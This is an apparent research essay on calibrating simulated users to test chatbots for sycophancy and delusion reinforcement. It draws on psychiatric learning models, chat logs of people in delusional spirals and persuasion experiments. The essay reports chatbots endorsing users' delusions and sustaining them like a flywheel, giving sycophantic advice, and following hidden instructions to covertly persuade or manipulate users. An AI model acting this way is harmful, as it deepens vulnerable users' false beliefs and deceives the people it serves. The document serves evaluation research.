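
Cognitive ability complicates the comparison further. Sheffield and colleagues' patients had an average estimated IQ of 105 before their illness, and the controls 115. The patients also did much worse on a short test of memory and verbal fluency. Across both groups, people with lower test scores left winning decks more often (a correlation of −0.36) and had a higher volatility belief (−0.23). Test scores did not help predict paranoia once the researchers controlled for the other measures. Even so, part of a patient's fitted volatility belief may reflect trouble keeping track of the decks, and that trouble would not necessarily make the patient suspicious of a colleague.

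Antipsychotic drugs may also change how patients learn, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Katthagen and colleagues list a study of 13 people at high risk of psychosis who had never taken antipsychotics. Their beliefs about volatility drifted towards a higher resting point than those of 13 controls. In another study, 24 unmedicated patients overestimated how often a game changed. Parameters from medicated patients may still be wrong for the users testers worry about most, such as people who have stopped taking medication or have never seen a doctor.

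In the study of unmedicated patients, the model adequately described 22 of the 24 controls but only 13 of the 24 patients, and it fitted worse in patients with more severe delusions and related symptoms. An average over only the patients whom a model describes well may therefore leave out the most severely ill.

Such an average may not be specific to psychosis either. MacDonald, Patzelt and colleagues found that patients with schizophrenia and patients with bipolar disorder both failed to make full use of rewarding options (*Computational Modeling of Reversal Learning Impairments in Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder*).

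### From cards to a friendly chatbot

Learning rates changed more than tenfold between Eckstein and colleagues' three games, although in each one participants chose between two or three options and saw the result. A conversation about whether one's colleagues are plotting differs from a card game far more than these games differ from one another.

Points are a player's only reason to care which deck is best. A man who suspects his colleagues may have years of memories that seem to support him, and he may have lost friends over it. Giving up the suspicion could mean admitting that he lost them for nothing. In the filter, a low variance could represent his certainty, but no parameter represents how much he would lose by being wrong. He also chooses what to ask the chatbot and what to leave out, whereas an experimenter decides what the cards show. A card game ends within an hour, but he can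 return to the chatbot every night.

The chatbot's friendliness may matter too, and the advice task gives weak evidence that familiarity does. In the second session of Karvelis and colleagues' study, participants expected the adviser to be more helpful and gave his advice more weight. They also followed it more often, but this did not make them more accurate. These results fit Morrin and colleagues' suggestion that a source gains influence as people get used to it, but the participants may simply have stopped suspecting the experimenters of a trick.

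The advice task also provides some evidence that fitted beliefs correspond to what people would say. At five points, Karvelis and colleagues asked participants whether the advice was helpful, random or misleading. The filter's estimate of their trust, based on their choices, was higher on average when they answered "helpful" than when they answered "misleading". This evidence is limited to opinions about a stranger in a lottery.

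Eckstein, Pike, Sheffield and their colleagues compared laboratory tasks only with one another, and did not measure how much the same people's beliefs changed in conversation. Their results therefore don't show whether someone with a high β in the beads task would also be easy for a chatbot to persuade.

### Simulating a population instead of a person

Better statistics can solve some of these problems. Hierarchical fitting estimates the parameters of a whole group together and pulls each person's value towards the group average, more strongly when the data are noisy. If the average β is 1.2, the reliability is 0.4, and fitting one woman's choices alone gives a β of 2.0, a simple version of the method would estimate her β at about 1.5.

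Fitting both sessions together also helps to separate noise from change. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' slot machine game, it raised the estimated stability of the learning rate for punishments from 0.63 to 0.85. In Pike and colleagues' study, average stability rose from 0.43 to 0.64, so measurement noise had hidden part of the stability. However, in one of that study's tasks, the stability of three of the four parameters stayed at zero. The higher figures describe the underlying trait, but a value fitted to one person in a single session remains noisy. Karvelis and colleagues did not use the method because their filter's fitting procedure relies on fixed assumptions about the parameters and can fail without them.

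A tester can estimate how a chatbot affects a group without knowing any one person's parameters, by drawing a thousand simulated users from the group's distribution. This often gives a different answer from simulating a single average user. Suppose users start at even odds and the chatbot supports a falsehood in every reply. After eight replies, a user with a β of 1.2 is 98% sure of the falsehood, so a tester who counts only users above 99% would record no harm. But if β varies among patients as in the example above, 29% of them would have passed 99%.

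The spread of the distribution also has to be right. If measurement error accounted for 60% of the variation in the fitted values, the true spread would be narrower and only 20% of patients would have passed 99%. A hierarchical model can estimate the true spread. The tester would also have to draw the parameters jointly. For example, people with a high volatility belief may tend to have a low ω2, and drawing each parameter separately would create combinations that hardly exist. Some of these correlations could be artefacts of trade-offs in the fitting, which is another reason to check for such trade-offs.

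A study of ten thousand card players would estimate the distribution of their volatility beliefs very precisely, but sampling from that distribution could still misrepresent people talking to a chatbot about their colleagues. Hierarchical fitting also can't correct an equation that doesn't describe the most severely ill patients. Researchers would have to fit β to people's conversations with chatbots to find out how it varies among them.

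## What records of real conversations and experiments with people can calibrate

Ashish Mehta and colleagues have fitted an equation to the kind of conversation that worries testers most. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, they analysed 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had voiced delusions while using them. Many of these people belonged to a support group, the Human Line Project, and media contacts referred others. A language model labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if the writer appeared to believe something impossible or highly implausible, not counting jokes and fiction. By these labels, 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

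The researchers wanted to test for the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues had proposed. The rival explanation is that chatbots merely echo their users, who would have kept voicing the same delusions no matter how the chatbot replied.

### Influence that builds up and fades

In the model, each delusional message leaves a trace that makes further delusional messages more likely. Traces add up if new messages arrive before the old traces have faded. Influence can run along four paths: from chatbot to human (CH), from human to chatbot (HC), from the human's earlier messages to later ones (HH), and from the chatbot's earlier messages to later ones (CC). Two equations describe how likely the next message is to endorse a delusion:

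log-odds for the user's next message = αH + βCH × zCH + βHH × zHH

log-odds for the chatbot's next message = αC + βHC × zHC + βCC × zCC

Here z is the trace left on a path, β is the strength of that path, and α is the baseline when there are no traces. These are not the α and β of Grether's rule. A third equation updates each trace:

new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

The number λ sets how fast the trace fades. The trace fades once with each message from the side being influenced, so with a half-life of one turn, half of the influence is gone by that side's next message.

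| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect on the next message, in log-odds | Average influence over the logs, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to human | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Human to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Human to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

The fourth column is calculated from the fitted values, and the other columns are from Mehta and colleagues. A delusional message from the user multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5, while a delusional reply multiplies the odds of a delusional next message from the user by about 1.7. But the user's influence fades so quickly that the chatbot's is larger by the third turn.

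The chatbot's earlier messages had the most influence. Under the fitted values, a chatbot that had endorsed delusions in every recent reply would have an 81% chance of doing so again, even if the user had stopped, compared with 7% for a chatbot with no such history. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it. They conclude that tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

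### Turning the human half into a simulated user

The user's equation could run on its own. After each reply from the target chatbot, a language model would label whether the reply endorses a delusion. A program would then update the two traces, calculate the probability that the user's next message endorses a delusion, and draw a random number to decide whether it does. A language model would write the message accordingly. The table shows the probabilities for a user with average values.

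| What has happened so far | Chance that the user's next message endorses a delusion |
|---|---|
| Neither side has endorsed a delusion | 5% |
| The chatbot did so in its last reply | 8% |
| Both did so in their last messages | 16% |
| The chatbot has done so in every reply for a long time, the user never | 11% |
| Both have done so in every message for a long time | 72% |

A chatbot can therefore raise this user's rate of delusional messages, but the user's own earlier messages do more to sustain it. If the chatbot in the last row stopped endorsing delusions while the user kept expressing them, the chance of another delusional message from the user would fall only to about 50%.

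The model also estimates that the strength of the chatbot's influence has a standard deviation of 0.62 between users. After a long run of delusional replies, an average user would endorse a delusion with a probability of 11%. The probability would be 17% for a user one standard deviation above average only in susceptibility to the chatbot, and 26% for a user one standard deviation above average only in baseline tendency to voice delusions. In this sample, differences in baseline tendency therefore mattered more than differences in susceptibility. These estimates of variation are rough because they come from only 19 people, and the model assumes that baseline tendency and susceptibility are unrelated.

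This simulated user has one advantage over a user who follows Grether's rule with an α below 1. As influence fades, the simulated user's belief moves back towards the person's own baseline instead of towards even odds.

Its drawbacks are more serious. The model counts only endorsements, so a reply that challenges the delusion has no effect, just like a reply about recipes. A test built on this equation could not reward a chatbot for a well-judged correction. Mehta and colleagues call for work on refusals and corrections. All traces also reset to zero when a new conversation begins, so a user who comes back every night for a month starts afresh each time. The labels describe what people wrote, not how sure they were. A man who is certain he has discovered faster-than-light travel but spends the evening asking for help with a cover letter would count as having no delusion that evening.

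### What the fit shows about cause

To test the feedback loop, Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the human from their model and refitted it. Twice the difference in log-likelihood, a standard measure of how much worse the smaller model fits, was 2988.49. The full model has three more parameters, so if the chatbot's messages had no effect, this figure would exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. The chatbot's messages therefore help to predict what the user writes next.

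They do not help much, however. The statistic is so large partly because the logs contain about 181,000 user messages. For a typical message, the improvement raises the probability that the model assigns to the actual label by less than 1%.

Better prediction also does not prove causation, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. A user who has not slept for two nights may become more delusional by the hour, and the chatbot's replies may reflect the change before the labels do. Labelling errors could have a similar effect. The labelling model found about 80% of the user messages that a majority of human raters considered delusional. Suppose it misses one such message, the chatbot endorses the idea, and the user repeats it. The data then show the chatbot endorsing the idea first, and the fitted model attributes the user's belief to the chatbot's reply. The labelling model also used the three preceding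 messages as context, so a delusional reply could have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional. The human raters themselves agreed only moderately about users' messages (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The choice of people matters at least as much. All 19 had been through a delusional episode, and most came forward because they felt a chatbot had harmed them. Without logs from people who had similar conversations and stayed well, nobody can tell whether the fitted susceptibility is unusual. The 19 could be as susceptible as anyone else and differ only in their baseline or in the hours they spent chatting. Most of the conversations in which the chatbot could be identified were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the chatbot half of the fitted model describes a long-outdated system. The human half may remain accurate for longer, but it too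 describes responses to GPT-4o's style.

Mehta and colleagues plan to release the labels in order, without the text. Other researchers could then fit their own equations to the same sequences, including the volatility models from psychiatry. However, labels limited to "delusional" or "not delusional" give such models little information.

### What users talk about and how long they stay

The labels come from a larger inventory of 28 codes that *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* developed for the same 19 people. The codes cover both users' and chatbots' messages. For example, separate codes mark when a user says they feel alone, when a user treats the chatbot as a person, and when a chatbot claims to have feelings. The researchers started with 53 codes and reduced them over several rounds of comparing their own labels with a language model's.

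A tester could use the inventory to make simulated users talk about the things real users talk about. All 19 people expressed affection for the chatbot and wrote as if it were sentient. A simulated user who only discusses a suspicion about colleagues, in a businesslike way, would leave out much of what happened in these conversations.

Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 80, so a small number of very long conversations contained most of the messages. A test that stops after 20 messages covers all of a typical conversation but only the opening of the long ones.

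The logs also give a first indication of what keeps people in a conversation. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to have feelings. A tester could make a simulated user less likely to leave after such messages, but it is unclear by how much, because people already absorbed in a conversation are probably both more affectionate and less inclined to stop.

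Rare codes need checking by hand. The language model flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers confirmed only 82 of them. Across the whole inventory, the language model agreed with the human majority nearly as well as the human raters agreed with one another.

### Replaying a transcript to a new chatbot

The simplest way to use real conversations in a test is to leave the user's words unchanged. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts of up to twenty messages from 18 people's chat logs. The chatbot under test replies to each user message in an excerpt, with all the earlier messages, including the original chatbot's replies, as context. A language model then scores the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or encouraging self-harm. The test returns to the original transcript for the user's next message, so the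 new reply never becomes part of the conversation.

All the chatbots did better than those in the original logs, where 86% of the scored replies in the delusion category showed delusional behaviour. The figure was 16% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. But it was also only 50% for GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, when it answered the same messages again. Moore and colleagues had selected excerpts because the original replies were harmful, so new replies from the same model would look better on average even if the model hadn't changed. The original chatbots may also have had memories of earlier conversations and hidden instructions that the replay lacks. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4's result with GPT-4o's 50% than with the original 86%. These chatbots date from spring 2026 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about the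 leading models of December 2026.

Replaying a recorded conversation removes doubt about whether the user is realistic, because the messages came from a real person and include that person's digressions and history. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. Few writers of test scripts would produce that much plausible history for a single question.

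The drawback is that the recorded user cannot react to new replies. Suppose a user writes that the chatbot has become conscious. The original chatbot agreed, but the new one gently explains why this is unlikely. The next recorded message thanks the chatbot for its honesty about its awakening, which would make no sense after the new reply, so DelusionEval restores the original one. A good reply therefore scores well but never changes the course of the conversation, and the test cannot show whether the explanation would have helped or whether the user would have left for a more agreeable chatbot.

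Replay also makes the new chatbot continue from delusional replies that it might never have written. Moore and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a chatbot that behaves well from the start may never end up in such a conversation. But replay is also a useful test of recovery, because chatbots' earlier replies strongly predicted their later ones in the logs. A tester could replay a real transcript up to a dangerous point and then let a simulated user take over. The opening would be authentic, and only the later part, in which the user responds to the new chatbot, would depend on a model of belief.

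### Advice that takes the user's side

Chat logs come from people who were harmed, and they cannot show what would have happened with a different chatbot. Experiments can test this as long as the stakes are low. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on sycophantic advice with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

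People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the chatbot. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The effect on feeling in the right was larger, at 1.5 and 2 points, perhaps because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones.

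A rough calculation shows how such a result could help to set how fast a simulated user updates its beliefs. The group with the disapproving chatbot averaged about 4.2 on the seven-point scale, and the other group 5.2. If 1 stands for a probability of 0% and 7 for 100%, these averages correspond to 53% and 70%, a difference of 0.74 in log-odds. If this difference is divided evenly over eight replies, and equally between the effects of approval and disapproval, each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. In the simulated loop between an ideal Bayesian and a sycophantic chatbot, each reply had a ratio of 1.5, almost nine times as strong in log-odds. The conversion from ratings to probabilities is crude, and first replies probably count for more than later ones. But even if the true effect of each endorsement were three times as large, a user calibrated on it would take far longer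 to become certain of anything than the users in that simulation.

The equal division is a guess, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. The disapproving chatbot might have caused most of the difference by making people doubt themselves, in which case sycophancy would have affected them very little.

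Two further results concern whether people give a chatbot's words more weight when it seems warm or human. Among the participants who read a single reply, neither a friendly tone nor being told that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to how right they felt. People trusted an adviser more when they were told it was human, but the same sycophantic text influenced them about equally either way. Trust may therefore be a poor guide to how much weight a simulated user should give each reply. These experiments do not test whether a chatbot gains influence through months of familiarity.

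The effects also held across ages, personalities and attitudes towards AI, so Cheng and colleagues concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. But personality questionnaires don't measure delusional thinking or learning rates, and an average difference between two groups doesn't show how much any one person changed.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

A simulated user talks about the subject of the test, while real users mostly talk about other things. An experiment from November 2026 shows how much this matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot app and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever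 the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of these then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When Velez and colleagues treated one question as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

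The main reason is that covert persuasion seldom happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app. When it did come up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. But the rarity of covert arguments is only part of the explanation. The estimated effect on people who received at least one because of the instructions was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations offered more openings heard more arguments but didn't change their minds more.

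The open conversation resembles a test with a simulated user who can't change the subject, while the eight weeks resemble ordinary life. A simulated user calibrated on the open conversation but presented as typical would exaggerate the danger of covert persuasion about tenfold. Sycophancy is likely to be different, because a user who already has a suspicion may bring it up every evening without being steered towards it. The experiment is therefore a better guide to a chatbot that pushes its own agenda than to one that agrees with what its users already fear.

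It also provides rare data on how long an effect lasts. In the third week, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it favourably to half of them. Attitudes in that group were 0.17 standard deviations more positive afterwards and still 0.10 more positive three weeks later. If the effect faded at a steady rate, its half-life would be about four weeks, but the margins of error are so wide that almost all or almost none of the effect could have remained.

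In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the chatbot's direct influence on the user fell by half in less than one turn. The two findings are compatible, because one concerns an attitude and the other concerns whether a person's next message voices a delusion. They suggest that a simulated user needs at least two rates of forgetting, a fast one for what is on the user's mind and a slow one for what the user believes, because an equation with a single rate would get one of them wrong.

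Weekly surveys in the eight-week study showed no build-up over time, but this is weak evidence against accumulation because participants had on average only two or three conversations in which basic income came up. Research on sycophancy suggests that repeated use can also have effects other than changes in belief. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. It found that a chatbot that always made people feel understood changed how they approached their friends and family. A simulated user in which only a belief changes would not show this effect.

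### Can a model forecast one person's change?

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can predict how a particular person will respond, which the results above do not show. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. For instance, someone who asked whether to start investing might get a chatbot that secretly promoted risky investments. For other participants the hidden aim was benevolent, and a control group talked to a chatbot with no hidden aim. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

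Giving the chatbot a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief. But many people hardly moved, while some moved a great deal. The average change in either direction was 15.7 points, the standard deviation was about 22, and the median was close to zero.

Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcript and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, which the researchers describe as moderate. But even GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four, was off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for a rule that predicts no change for anyone. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as that rule, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 did slightly worse. A model can predict the direction of change better than chance and still gain almost nothing in accuracy if it also predicts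 changes for the many people whose ratings stay the same.

A simulated user has a harder task than these forecasters, who read everything the real person wrote, including any "I hadn't thought of that". A simulated user also has to write the person's side of the conversation. All four models came out in 2024 or 2025, though, and the leading models of December 2026 might do better. No forecaster could predict the part of the variation that is noise, such as the somewhat different answers people might give if they rated the same statement twice within half an hour without a conversation. The study did not include a group that did this, so the size of the noise is unknown.

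Shen and colleagues also gave the models a profile of each participant, with age, education, personality, moral values and attitudes to AI. The profiles made little difference, except that DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42. This is evidence against prompted personas, which consist largely of such descriptions. We don't know whether a fitted parameter would do better, because nobody measured how these participants weigh evidence.

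Existing tools for detecting manipulation did much worse than the forecasters. Shen and colleagues applied the instructions from four earlier test frameworks to every conversation, and the only resulting score related to how far people's beliefs moved was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.14. A chatbot may use manipulative tactics without changing the user's mind, or change it without using any, so scores for its tactics can't replace measurements of belief for calibrating a simulated user.

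### What each record offers

Two smaller data sets belong in the comparison. One is the belief trajectories from the PersuasionTrace study, which show in the most detail how quickly beliefs change within a conversation. The other is the confidence ratings from the number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

| Record | Speed of change | Persistence | Differences between people | Clinical relevance |
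|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dynamics of Delusion* | Turn by turn, for delusional messages but not for belief | Within one conversation | Estimated from 19 people | High, but no comparison group |
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* | No | Length of conversations | Topics and habits of 19 people | High, but no comparison group |
| DelusionEval | No, it measures only the chatbot | No | No | Real users' messages, without their reactions |
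| Cheng and colleagues | Total effect of eight replies | No | Only by group and questionnaire | Low |
| Velez and colleagues | Total effect of one conversation and of eight weeks | Three weeks, imprecisely | Only by group | Low |
| Shen and colleagues | Total change over five to ten turns | No | Good: before and after ratings from 1,035 people | Low |
| PersuasionTrace participants | After each of about four messages | No | Good for a few claims | Low |
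| Number puzzle | Start and end of three rounds | No | Yes, for a harmless guess | Very low |

The records fall into two groups with little overlap. The chat logs follow people through serious delusions for months but contain no belief reports. The experiments collect such reports from the general public, mostly in a single sitting and on subjects that worry few people. No record contains repeated belief reports from people with psychosis, or at risk of it, while they use a chatbot in ordinary life.

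None of them includes a beads task or a reversal game either, but adding one would be fairly easy. If the next thousand people in a study like Shen and colleagues' played one of these games before the conversation, researchers could add each person's fitted parameters to the forecast and see whether they improve it, even though age and personality did not.

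## How a simulated user should be tested against people

A simulated user can behave like people in card games but not in conversation, or reproduce their average behavior but not that of individuals. A single realism score would hide these differences, so testers need separate comparisons with human data. The table lists five, roughly from easiest to hardest to pass.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
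| Task data | Simulated players choose as the people behind their parameters did | They show the gap between patients and controls but switch far too often |
| Spread of trajectories | As many simulated users as people stay put, jump early or drift back | The average matches, but every simulated user moves a moderate amount |
| Held-out individuals | Predictions for new people beat the average of others who started with the same belief | Predictions are no better than that average |
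| Changed chatbot | Users fitted on one kind of chatbot behaviour predict how people respond to another | They predict the effect of agreement but not of correction |
| Ranking of chatbots | The order matches human data, including for new chatbots | The order depends on which language model plays the user |

Hauke and colleagues ran the task-data test on their advice game by repeating their behavioural analysis on the fitted model's predictions. When the adviser became unreliable, the predicted choices of patients changed less than those of controls, as in the real data. For people at high risk of psychosis, the same difference from controls was clear in the real data (p = 0.009 before correction) but weaker in the predictions (p = 0.064). A model should pass this test easily because it was fitted to the same choices.

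A tester can judge the spread of trajectories by splitting the human data at random into two halves. Simulated users pass if they differ from one half no more than the other half does.

A simulated user can pass the ranking test by luck. A random order is right one time in six for three chatbots and one time in 120 for five. If the simulated user has failed the other tests, even a correct ranking of five old chatbots gives little reason to trust how it ranks a new one.

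*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* measured how much different chatbots raised or lowered people's confidence in a number puzzle, and these data can be used for a small ranking test. Ordering the chatbots by their effect on confidence should give the same result for simulated users as for people. Swapping the confirming and default chatbots would not count as a failure, because their effects on people did not differ significantly (p = 0.16).

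### Why realistic wording passes none of the tests

None of the five tests measures whether a message sounds human, because wording matters only through its effect on the chatbot's replies. Judges of wording can also prefer simulated users to real ones. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model scored simulated users at 0.851 and a set of reference dialogues at 0.772, partly because the simulated users wrote longer, more cooperative conversations.

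A simulated user's message can be plausible but express the wrong belief, as tutoring research shows. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models write real pupils' next messages in online maths lessons. When the pupil had made a mistake, prompted models made the same mistake only 1% to 3% of the time. A model given a summary of that pupil's behaviour in the same lesson did so 19% of the time. Small models trained on other pupils' lessons wrote much more like pupils, but reproduced the mistake only 5% to 8% of the time. This is a serious weakness for sycophancy tests, where a simulated user has to hold the false beliefs that people hold.

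Instructing a simulated user to sound more human can also make it less similar to people overall. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks, playing customers of an airline or a shop. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. In a small trial with 50 tasks, the researchers then rewrote one model's instructions to correct such habits. Some of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

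In the full comparison, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The human score is the realistic target, since people don't match each other perfectly.

### How much error is acceptable

Two people who start with the same belief and talk to the same chatbot can end up far apart. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on maths problems or documents with a chatbot. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same chatbot. They rated the chatbot differently in 85% of these pairs, and in 35% only one of them reached the right answer. A simulated user that fails where one particular person succeeded may therefore still be realistic.

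Suppose 200 people start at 40% confidence and, after the same conversation, their beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points. If we predicted the group average for everyone, the typical error would be about 16 points. Part of that error comes from noise in the ratings. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8 points, even a perfect model of each person would be off by about 6. A simulated user with an error of 17 points therefore predicts individuals no better than the group average does. One with an error of 12 points captures about half of the predictable variation.

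The replay test in PersuasionTrace compared simulated users with other people who had similar starting beliefs. A stricter version would add the group average and an estimate of the noise. Moore and colleagues also ran control conversations in which participants rated one claim while discussing an unrelated one, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Such ratings would show how much people's answers change without any relevant argument.

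Raw accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a model predicts a person's survey answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. These "digital twins" were 74.8% accurate on average, but random answers scored 62.9%, and personas containing only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated was only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic personas.

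The twins also varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), a survey of trust in health care, likewise found that twins' answers clustered around the middle. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of the European Social Survey in which accuracy in predicting averages was unrelated to accuracy in predicting individuals.

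### Chatbots that do better with simulated users

Differences between simulated and real users can change how well a chatbot appears to perform. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the customer-service chatbot completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users volunteered more information and complained less when something went wrong.

Simulated users can overstate or understate how well a chatbot does with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 shop tasks with participants from four countries. The chatbot succeeded with 39% of American participants on tasks that it completed 60% of the time with simulated users, and with 31% on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users. Some of this difference between simulated and human results is regression to the mean, because the researchers had sorted the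 tasks by only five simulated runs each. But the findings suggest that testers can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount. In a larger set of tasks, changing only the language model that played the user moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

An overly cooperative simulated user could distort the result of a sycophancy test in either direction, depending on whether it accepts agreement or correction too readily.

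Dou and colleagues report the most favourable results. When they added a profile of each person's knowledge, preferences or writing habits to the simulated user's instructions, the correlation between simulated and human ratings of chatbots rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. These results are encouraging for comparing chatbots, but the correlations are across 27 groups of conversations, not individuals. GPT-4o also extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulated user then had to match, so the test did not use held-out data.

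Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulated user and another to evaluate it. They also suggest having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking of chatbots holds. Developers could do the same for sycophancy at modest cost, using harmless topics.

Tests of a changed chatbot need new materials, because language models are trained on text about famous experiments. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to keep the preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The models in all these studies are older than the leading models of December 2026, which may do better. But Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators.

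### A proposed study of 450 people

A proposed study, which nobody appears to have carried out, would test whether parameters from an advice task predict how an individual's belief changes in a conversation. Half of the 450 participants would have current psychotic symptoms, ranging from mild to clearly psychotic, and half would have none. Everyone would play Hauke and colleagues' advice task and talk to a chatbot later the same day. Fitted parameters can change within two weeks, so they are most likely to predict belief change when the task and conversation happen on the same day.

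The conversation would be a longer version of the number puzzle. Participants would see 15-25-35 instead of the famous 2-4-6, which a prompted persona would recognise. The true rule is three odd numbers, but a typical first guess would probably be numbers that rise by ten. Participants would rate from 0 to 100 how likely their guess is to be right. In each of eight rounds, the chatbot would show another sequence and participants would rate their first guess again, even if they now preferred a different guess.

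A random half of the participants would receive impartial feedback, meaning sequences from a random list, such as 7-91-33. The others would receive agreeable feedback, meaning sequences that also fit their guess, such as 45-55-65. A program would choose the sequences, and the chatbot's wording would be the same for both groups. Participants would be warned at the start that the chatbot can make mistakes, and in round six everyone would see a sequence that breaks the true rule, such as 20-41-8. For the agreeable group, this would usually be the first contradiction, so their response would show how easily a belief strengthened by agreement weakens.

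Researchers can calculate how probable each sequence is under each rule, so they don't need a language model to score the evidence.

In Hauke and colleagues' simulations, the fitting method reliably recovered four of seven parameters: the resting point of the volatility belief (m3), the speed of learning about the adviser (ω2), the weight on advice (ζ) and the randomness of choices. The study would use only these four. The researchers would use data from 150 participants to learn how the parameters translate into belief change in conversation. They would then fix every equation and predict the belief trajectories of the other 300 participants from only their task parameters, starting belief and type of feedback.

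The predictions would have to beat each of these rivals:

- The average trajectory of people with the same starting belief and feedback.
- The same average adjusted for symptom score, age and general ability.
- A prompted persona played by a leading language model, which receives the person's starting belief, symptoms and age, and a description in words of how they played the advice task. The researchers would average 20 runs, so that chance variation does not count against it.
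- The same equation with the group's average parameters.

The main outcome would be a person's average rating over the eight rounds minus their starting rating. For each rival, the researchers would calculate how far its prediction was from each person's outcome, and how far it was from the individual prediction. If the fitted parameters contain extra information, these two differences will correlate. The preregistered threshold would be a 95% confidence interval for the correlation entirely above 0.1 against every rival, because a weaker correlation would mean the parameters add too little to justify the extra work.

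The sample size depends on the assumed true effect. If people's tendency to update in the task and in conversation correlates at 0.5, and the measurements have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the observed correlation would be about 0.3. About 243 people are needed for a 90% chance of showing that a correlation of 0.3 exceeds 0.1 for any one rival. Recruiting 300 would be sensible, to allow for as much dropout as in the original puzzle's random group. If about 125 people with symptoms finished, they alone would give a 93% chance of showing that a correlation of 0.3 is above zero.

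A correlation of 0.3 between predicted and actual ratings would reduce the typical prediction error by less than 5%, so the simulated user would not be a convincing copy of any one person. The predictions could still identify a vulnerable group. If ratings varied as much as they did with the confirming chatbot in the original puzzle, the 10% of people with the highest predictions would end about 11 points above the average.

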